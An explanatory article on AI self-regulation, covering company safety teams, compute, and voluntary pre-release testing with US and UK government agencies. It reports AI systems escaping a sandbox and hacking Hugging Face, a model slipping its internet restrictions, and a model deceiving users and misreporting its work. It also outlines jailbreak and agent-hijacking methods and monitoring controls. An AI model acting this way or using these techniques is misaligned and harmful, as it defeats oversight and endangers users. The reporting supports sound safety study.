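# Internal safety teams and compute for government AI testing as self-regulation

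## The promises, the agencies and the basic terms

Self-regulation in artificial intelligence means that the companies building AI systems set and enforce their own rules, with or without a government's encouragement. In the United States and the United Kingdom, it has taken two forms. Companies staff internal teams to study and test the safety of their own models, sometimes alongside government researchers. They also promise computing power for that work, or for tests that a government runs. Neither country's national law generally requires this.

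The most relevant companies are the frontier developers, which train the most capable models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Two small government agencies are also involved. The US center is an office of the Commerce Department that has changed its name twice. The UK institute, formally the AI Security Institute, is part of the British government's science and technology department.

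### Testing, and what it uses up

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, run and test AI models. They measure it in chip-hours (a thousand chips running for a day make 24,000 chip-hours), in arithmetic operations, or in money. Each answer a model gives uses a little compute, and serious testing requires many answers.

Much of that testing is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes it as simulating attacks or misuse to work out how to prevent them. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) describes four experts at the UK institute doing this. They asked a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax, and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands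 of automated questions and prompts, until it produced a list of materials and a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team passes such findings to the companies, which try to fix the fault and report back.

Pre-deployment testing happens before the public gets a model, while the developer can still fix it, restrict it or hold it back.

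A company's safety team draws on the same supply of chips as its other teams. Chip time used for red-teaming is unavailable for training the next model or serving paying customers, and product teams can justify their requests with revenue. Outsiders can rarely see how much this competition limits safety work at a particular company. But according to The New York Times, worldwide investment in AI safety is small compared with the sums spent on building and selling the technology.

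Public agencies rarely have a frontier model of their own or a cluster of chips large enough to train one. The UK's AI Security Institute is unusually well placed, with priority access to publicly funded computing worth more than £1.5 billion. The US center's whole budget is $10 million a year, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). But public chips do not give an agency access to companies' models. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for testing, and it had no power to demand access. Its researchers also get no information about how the companies train their leading models.

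### Regulation, self-regulation and the agreements in between

Car safety is a familiar example of regulation, and the Associated Press compared it with AI. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national safety standards that manufacturers cannot opt out of.

A bill now before Congress, the American AI Security Act, would do something similar for AI. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on November 10, 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to their most powerful models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days for its review and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's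 recommendations before release, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

Under self-regulation, the developer chooses the tests, runs them and decides how the results affect the release. A government may have asked for a company's promise, and a president may have signed it, but no official can fine the company for breaking it.

A voluntary agreement with an agency falls between the two. It is more than self-regulation because government experts do the testing, using their own methods and sometimes their own secret information. But the developer still decides whether to sign, what to hand over and whether to act on the findings. The US agreements are memoranda of understanding, which Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) described as not legally binding. President Donald Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 also relies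 on voluntary testing. It asks companies to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before wider release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes the order's statement that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Developers share models with the US center voluntarily, and the center cannot give them orders, but the US government has other ways to stop a release. In 2026 the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the center was only peripherally involved in those decisions.

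### The US center

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute after President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* made it industry's main point of contact in government for testing. Its tasks were to sign voluntary agreements with developers, concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and guard American technology against burdensome regulation abroad. The center was renamed again in autumn 2026, after Trump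 ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", an order covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The list of tasks on NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is nearly word for word the 2025 list. The center has never had the power to compel a company to do anything. Lutnick said of AI models in May 2025, "we're not going to regulate it", in remarks reprinted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. As of June 2026 the center had no statute of its own, though a House committee advanced a bill that month to put it into law, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

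### The UK institute

The British body grew out of a taskforce that had worked since April 2023, according to the OECD's entry *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute on November 2, 2023, announcing it in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, and the institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The paper argued for a public tester because most evaluations of the most advanced models were taking place inside the companies that made them, where nobody outside could verify the results, and because tests that bear on national security need very sensitive knowledge that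 only governments have. The paper also said that the institute is not a regulator, does not aim to declare any system "safe", and takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model. In 2026 the institute still had no regulatory power, but companies found its expertise useful and the government listened to it.

### The agreements, 2023 to 2026

Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made the first of the main voluntary commitments on July 21, 2023, when they accepted a list of eight from the Biden administration. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they agreed to red-team their models for biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks and for the ability to copy themselves, using both internal and outside experts. They also agreed to share information about dangerous capabilities with one another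 and with governments, guard their unreleased models against theft, reward outsiders for reporting flaws, label AI-generated images and sound, and publish reports on each significant new model. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

Where the 2023 text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than any on the market at the time, which left out the products people were then using. It also has no enforcement mechanism, and the Associated Press, in *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023), noted the lack of detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The companies meant their promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues,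 so the promises arguably still stand. No federal law had covered those issues by December 1, 2026, when Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, described the leading House bill on frontier AI as still under revision.

Government testers got a formal role on August 29, 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements, the first of their kind, gave the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as building on the previous year's commitments. The institute also planned to work closely with its UK counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

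On May 5, 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements of the same type. Meta, which had joined the 2023 commitments, was not in the announcement. Anthropic and OpenAI continued to take part under updated memoranda, a Commerce spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers frequently hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Testers want a version without the usual refusals, called a helpful-only model, because refusals hide what a model can do.

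Trump's June order came four weeks later. The administration finished the detailed framework for the testing in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI went further than the order did and called for compulsory pre-release testing of the most powerful models by the US center. The Decoder, in *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, suspected both real concern and self-interest, since compulsory reviews would favor large, well-funded companies.

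The most recent agreement is the White House Accord of September 29, 2026, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president. The executives committed their companies to four layers of controls and audits, from internal monitoring up to a board committee. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirement. The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, as quoted by The Free Press Journal in *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*. The United States is staying with self-regulation for now, Duball wrote in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the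 only companies that were among the first seven of 2023, have testing agreements with the US center and signed the Accord.

### A team, a share of compute, and help with government tests

People often talk about these commitments as one promise to "take safety seriously". They contain separate promises, and no single document contains them all.

| Agreement | Internal team | Compute | Government tests |
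|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | A general commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams" | None | Red-teaming with outside experts; no government tester named |
| Testing memoranda, August 2024 | None announced | None announced | Access to major new models before and after release |
| Testing agreements, May 2026 | None announced | None announced | Access before and after release |
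| White House Accord, September 2026 | A team to check that controls work and that the company fixes problems | None in the four layers | An independent outside auditor or evaluator; no government tester named |

A company that promises a safety team agrees to employ staff whose job includes finding fault with its products, and to let them do it. It can technically keep that promise while giving the team too few people, too few chips or no say over a release. The 2023 wording would be nearly impossible to break because it specifies no size, budget or powers for the team, whereas the Accord at least gives the team a task.

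A compute pledge is a promise to give a stated amount or share of compute to a stated purpose. It can be far more exact than a promise to empower a team, because chip-hours can be counted. Yet the compute column in the table is empty. Companies that have made such pledges did so in their own announcements, and each company holds the records that would show whether the compute went to its stated purpose.

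Help with government tests means giving an agency a model early enough, and in a suitable form, for its experts to examine it. It can also mean supplying compute to run the tests and staff to answer questions. The agency, as well as the company, can tell whether the company kept its word, because the agency can see when the model arrived and whether the safeguards were off. The Accord leaves the agency's role unsettled, since the outside check it provides for is an auditor that the company takes on as a partner. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies are also encouraged to set up internal evaluation systems or hire their own evaluators.

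## How a company builds an internal safety team

A safety team at a frontier developer may do any of three jobs. Research teams look for ways to make models behave as intended and to detect when they do not. Checking teams test whether the company's existing safeguards work. Liaison teams prepare models, data and documents for people outside the company, including government testers. One person can do all three jobs in the same week, but each job requires different authority. Researchers can do good work with no say over releases, but checking achieves little if the company is free to ignore the findings.

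All three kinds of team have the same employer. Executives choose the team leaders, set their budgets and their share of the chips, and can reorganize or dismiss them. So a lot depends on who hears about a problem after a team finds it, and who makes the final decision.

### Research teams

OpenAI's safety researchers study, among other things, monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can spot a model's mistakes or unsafe behavior from its reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is easier to catch if it writes down its intention to cheat. Such research affects releases only indirectly, by giving reviewers better tests.

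In July 2026, OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). A merger like this can help because safety researchers need access to models during training, and a shared boss can get it for them. But that boss also has to weigh safety delays against research progress, and may decide before anyone higher up hears of the issue.

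Research teams are easy to close because a product can ship without them. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Anthropic has kept its teams, but Mrinank Sharma, head of its Safeguards Research Team, left in February 2026. Sharma wrote in a farewell post, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". The remark describes general pressure and does not identify a finding that executives ignored.

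### Checking teams

OpenAI starts checking its models during training. Software inspects a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators, which look for unauthorized access, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Likely breaches of critical security boundaries go to the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this monitoring uses additional compute equal to an estimated 20% of the compute being monitored.

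OpenAI's rules let staff stop a training run without asking the board. About a month after the company described these rules, it had trouble following them. A research model found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, and there was confusion about whether it should have. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

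The people who check a model for safety have less power over its release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's April 2025 rulebook for catastrophic risks, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The framework forbids releasing a model with "High" capabilities in a dangerous area until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and leadership judges whether they do. For "Critical" capabilities, safeguards must also be in place during development.

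The board committee could overrule them. When OpenAI made it an independent committee of the board, Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported that the company had given it the power to delay a release until the model meets safety criteria. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. In its account from November, OpenAI still mentions both the advisory group and the board committee, but it says decisions "may be" reviewed with the advisory group.

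It can be hard to tell from outside whether a company has an internal safety team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. Both accounts could be partly right, since a company can keep a team's name and move its people, or do the reverse.

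Anthropic's equivalent rulebook is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which borrowed its graded safety levels from American biosafety laboratories. In the version in force in early 2025, a second-level model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but unreliably and in no more detail than a web search. A third-level model could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge make one. Anthropic would have to add protections before releasing such a model, and if it could not do so in time, it would have to weaken the model or postpone the release. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) describes these rules, drawing on a Bloomberg report.

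A rule like that helps a checking team, because the team can point to it when executives are in a hurry. Anthropic has since loosened it. According to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose complaints appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy's third version drops the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about the risks. Calvin also objected that a separate Anthropic compliance framework has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company.

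Twelve companies published rulebooks of this kind after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new laws increasingly build them into reporting requirements.

### Liaison teams

Liaison work includes writing. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with each major launch, and resigned in October 2026. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes Robinson as writing that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and blaming their culture more than any missing rule. Someone in that job can make a problem public, which may embarrass the company into fixing it, but does not set the launch date.

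State and European law now require some of these documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the catastrophic risks named in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the "systemic" risks named in the European Union's AI Act. It applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally. OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices beyond what the law requires.

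Outside testers also need things that no published report contains. OpenAI has said that its outside assessors can get source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from partway through training. They can also talk to the researchers who did the work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Someone inside the company has to choose this material, hand it over and answer questions about it. The testers need that person to be candid, but the company has secrets to protect.

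In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay inside a test environment broke out and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated, and Tomek Korbak was its main technical contact at OpenAI. OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. Korbak said the company cited how he had communicated with METR as the reason, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

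OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that an internal investigation found a breach of trust going beyond what they had described. It denies the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries the company's full statement, which does not specify the breach. An outsider has no good way to decide who is right, but the case shows how much discretion an employer has here. Liaison staff will learn what they may not tell an evaluator only after breaking the rule, unless the company writes it down beforehand.

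### The White House Accord's four layers

The closest thing to a common design for internal teams is the White House Accord, which is about a page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each of the six signatories agreed to do four things:

1. Run internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
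2. "Empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the same controls work.
4. Designate an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee all this and make sure that the company fixes what the others find.

The words about hacking came after a summer in which Anthropic reported four cases of its models accessing other organizations' systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

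In the terms used above, the second layer is a checking team. The most useful provision for that team is in the fourth layer, where the board committee receives reports from both internal and outside auditors. A finding can then reach the board without first going through an executive who wants to ship the model.

The Accord leaves out nearly everything else that would make such a team strong. Its four layers include no compute pledge and no role for government testers. They set no minimum size or budget for the team, do not protect its leader from dismissal, and give nobody the power to stop a release. As Business Standard points out, the Accord also has no common auditor or single testing method, so each company picks its own. It does not mention research or liaison teams.

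The signatories agreed to meet regularly and set standards, which could fill some of these gaps. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a safety standards body for early 2027, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. In both cases the companies would write the standards they have to meet. Microsoft, which agreed in May to let the US center test its models, is not even morally bound by the accord. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

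It is unclear whether the four layers would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, since OpenAI had an advisory group and a board committee more than a year before it happened. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, someone at OpenAI had spotted the danger but lacked the standing to make executives act. The Accord helps with this only if the board committee is willing to side with the safety team.

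### Safety cases and staged reviews at OpenAI

After the break-in, OpenAI reorganized its checks around stages. A model starts in research, where OpenAI trains and tests it in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. It then moves to internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, and finally to external deployment, where the public can use it. OpenAI requires a safety review before each move. This fixes a weakness of reviewing models only before public launch, since the Hugging Face agents did their damage during testing.

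OpenAI's safeguards change from stage to stage. During training, the company does not yet trust a model to behave well, so it relies mostly on containment and monitoring. The cluster has no live internet access, virtual machines separate the model from the underlying computers, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out. Internal deployment is riskier in some ways, because employees can give a model access to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages and its code. OpenAI then depends more on the model's good behavior and on real-time monitoring, and it is particularly worried about data leaks, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

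OpenAI also now uses safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough to go ahead. The people who want to proceed have to make that argument, whereas in an ordinary review a checker has to find a problem to delay a project. With a safety case, a gap in the evidence is a reason to wait.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how the requirement applies to individual research jobs. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. A central system called Control Room gives each job an identity number and checks its authorization whenever it requests output from a model. If a monitoring system triggers a stop, Control Room blocks further requests, and output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests.

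This is an improvement on September, when someone had to shut the job down by hand. But the 35 seconds start when the stop order arrives, and much of the delay in September came before that, while people were unsure what to do. OpenAI also approves its own safety cases. It says its four outside assessors will "complement" them, but the assessors' published terms don't give them a veto.

### The staffing shifts of autumn 2026

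On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the largest movement of staff into safety work that autumn. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They came mainly from pre-training (the first and longest stage of training), reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards) and inference (running finished models). More than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were now moving too, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

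Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and the company wanted time to meet a higher standard. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so six weeks is a meaningful delay. The company will also try waiting 14 days before using its newest models to help build stronger ones, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*.

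These people came from the teams that make models more capable, so Anthropic gives up some of that work by moving them, which it might not do by hiring new safety staff. It's less clear how many of them will do any checking. Much of the work Amodei described is computer security: sealed-off clusters for the most sensitive models, replacements for outside software, and repairs to more than 18,000 security flaws in the company's own systems. That protects models from theft, which matters, but it does little to restrain Anthropic. The arrangement is also informal so far, and the executives who moved 100 people in November can move them back a few months later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called the company's actions first steps that "we hope to formalize over time".

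OpenAI's record this year is harder to interpret. It lost its head of safety in July and its lead writer of safety reports in October, and fired three safety researchers in between. Over the same months it added staged reviews, expanded monitoring, and said it was putting more compute into understanding how its models reason and act. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they had taken a step with their own next flagship model similar to Anthropic's delay.

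### Can a team restrain the company that pays it?

Companies have delayed or dropped models over what their own staff found, so employees can sometimes hold back their employer. But the known cases vary a lot in how much they prove. Executives may still overrule a finding that threatens enough revenue, and the employees who made it may fear for their careers if they object.

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of internal tests stopping a release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done. Jain said it was also worse about exceeding its authority. It would continue a task without asking permission, and at times it turned to outside tools and services even where that might be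 unsafe.

Those faults would have annoyed customers too. Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so OpenAI had a new product to sell in the meantime, and it hoped to train new models from the same base. The case is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can detect deception and that its managers pay attention to the results, but it is little evidence of what they would do with a model that was both dangerous and very profitable.

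In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own releases, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of testing, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision "painful", according to Infobae. The team got its delay despite commercial pressure to launch, but the delay was short, and the case doesn't show what would have happened if the tests had gone badly.

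Delaying Mythos cost Anthropic more. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei said the company held the model back for four months. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, accepts that this and several similar choices were expensive, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced the company to make several of them. OpenAI's pauses in August and September were also expensive, but they came after its models had escaped their restrictions, so they are better evidence of how the company reacts to an accident than of whether a warning alone would have led it to pause.

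A company can weaken its safety team without overruling it, by leaving it too little time to find problems. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its safety testers days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* quotes Heidecke, who then ran preparedness at OpenAI, as saying that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Automated tests do run faster, so the shorter schedule doesn't prove that testing got worse.

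These cases are not enough to tell how often safety teams win, because companies announce delays that make them look responsible, while an overruled warning tends to come out only when someone leaks it or resigns. In the delays described here, safety teams gave reasons to wait and the executives accepted them. No safety team or board committee stopped a release over the executives' objections. Amodei's own proposals for legislation would let regulators block a release, rather than leave the decision to executives.

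## How joint research with a government agency works

Under the voluntary agreements, government testers cannot stop a release either. But the company does not employ them, and they can look for faults that its own staff missed. A collaboration usually starts with a signed document. The company then gives government experts access to some of its systems, the experts attack those systems and report what they find, and the company makes repairs.

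### Memoranda and research agreements

Most of these collaborations rest on a memorandum of understanding, a signed statement of what both sides intend to do. The British government has published the one it signed with Google DeepMind in December 2025. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), from Britain's science and technology department (DSIT), runs for 36 months. Like the US memoranda, it is not legally binding, and it creates no financial commitments. Taking part is not supposed to affect Google's chances of winning government contracts.

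Under the memorandum's only clause on access to models for testing, Google DeepMind will give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum names no models, sets no minimum time before release and does not mention helpful-only versions. Google DeepMind could meet this commitment by providing a model either two months or two days before release. Loose wording is useful when models change every few months, because technical staff can settle the details for each one. NIST describes the US center's agreements of May 2026 as flexible for this reason.

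Memoranda are also easy to rewrite. According to MeriTalk, the center has renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is a more formal contract that lets a federal laboratory and a private organization do research together. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but federal law does not let it pay its partner. The center has signed CRADAs with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for confidential computing, and with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. Both agreements are for developing better testing methods, and neither gives the center early access to a frontier model.

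### What the company hands over

Testers who have only the public product can attack it the way any customer could. They find more if the company shows them how its defenses work. OpenAI gave the UK institute that kind of access in May 2025, when the institute began red-teaming its safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute received:

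- prototypes of safeguards that OpenAI had not made public
- helpful-only models
- OpenAI's internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
- the chain of thought (the written reasoning) of the models that OpenAI uses as safety monitors
- versions of the system with particular defenses switched off, so that the testers could attack the rest separately

OpenAI also turned off the system that bans accounts for suspicious activity. With it on, the testers would soon have lost their access.

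Anthropic gave both agencies a similar package to test its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block attempts to get dangerous material out of a model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the package as including models at every level of protection, from none to full. A tester can develop an attack on an unprotected model and then add the defenses back to see which one stops it.

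Anthropic also let the testers see the classifiers' scores, which estimate how harmful a piece of text is. An ordinary attacker learns only whether a message got through, but a tester who sees the score can tell when a small change of wording has lowered it, and can keep revising in that direction.

Access like this makes the tests harsher than most real attacks. OpenAI points out that criminals have none of these advantages, so they would struggle to find some of the flaws the institute found. That's fair, although an attacker with a lot of time can make up for some of the missing information. A defense that survives such a test has therefore passed a harder one than the public could run.

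Neither company's list includes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. The preparation still takes a lot of work. OpenAI built special configurations in response to the institute's early results, and someone has to supply the compute for all the attempts.

### Where the testing takes place

In the 2025 cases, the agencies seem to have worked largely on the companies' own systems. OpenAI switched off its account bans for the institute, which would have been unnecessary if the institute had been running a separate copy of the model. Using the company's systems is convenient, but the company may be able to read what the testers type. That is a problem when the questions are secret, as they could be in a test of whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon.

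The US center's agreements of May 2026 allow testing in classified environments, which are networks and rooms cleared for secret information. Experts from other agencies can take part in the evaluations, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security the center convenes. NIST has not explained whose computers the models run on in these settings, or whether company employees with security clearances may attend.

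Testing a model in a classified room protects the government's secrets better than the company's. A developer has good reason not to copy its most valuable model onto someone else's machines, and an intelligence agency has equally good reason not to send its test questions to a developer. The center's work with OpenMined aims to solve this problem. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes research into evaluations that keep the data, the model or the test questions confidential.

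The partners will use PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software. It lets a researcher run a computation on data on another organization's server and get back only the results that the data's owner approves. In a model test, the agency could learn a model's score without holding the model, and the developer could supply the model without seeing the test questions.

This would help a great deal if it worked on frontier models, but the March 2026 agreement covers research into methods, and the announcement lists no frontier developer as a partner. NIST's examples of what the research might help measure are effects on workers and productivity, which are much less sensitive subjects than weapons.

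### Attacks on Anthropic's classifiers

The US center and the UK institute tested several versions of the classifiers, before and after Anthropic deployed them, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The attacks they found included several universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single trick that gets a model to answer many different requests it should refuse, so an attacker who finds one can reuse it. Anthropic described five groups of findings.

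| What the government testers did | How Anthropic responded |
|---|---|
| Misled early classifiers with hidden instructions and false notes in the text | Patched the weaknesses |
| Built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that the standard detection missed them | Restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness |
| Disguised harmful requests with ciphers and swapped characters | Improved its detection of disguised content |
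| Hid harmful material among harmless text, using methods tailored to Anthropic's defenses | Made targeted improvements to its filters |
| Built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was still using the result to improve its safeguards in September 2025 |

The restructuring is the most impressive response. A patch blocks one known attack, but a determined attacker will look for variations. Anthropic tried to block those too, although doing so takes more engineering and nobody could have forced it to.

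Anthropic doesn't say how many flaws the testers found or how long it took to fix them once reported, though it says it was in daily contact with the agencies during critical phases. It also doesn't say how well the restructured safeguards did when the testers attacked them again. Its account is good evidence that government testers found serious weaknesses in its defenses, but it is harder to judge how much safer the repairs made Claude.

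### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, carries out tasks on a computer for its user, including on websites where the user has logged in. Staff at the US center used early access to the product to learn how it worked. They then attacked the released version and found two security flaws that were new to OpenAI. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used the flaws to take control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on other websites.

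At first the center's team thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections would block an attack. The team then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. The team used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. The team reported them immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

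This case has the clearest measurements of the 2025 cases, and it is good evidence that an agency can add to a company's own testing. The attack required people who understood both conventional hacking and language models. OpenAI's own tests had not caught the flaws before release, so the flaws were presumably in a product that customers were already using.

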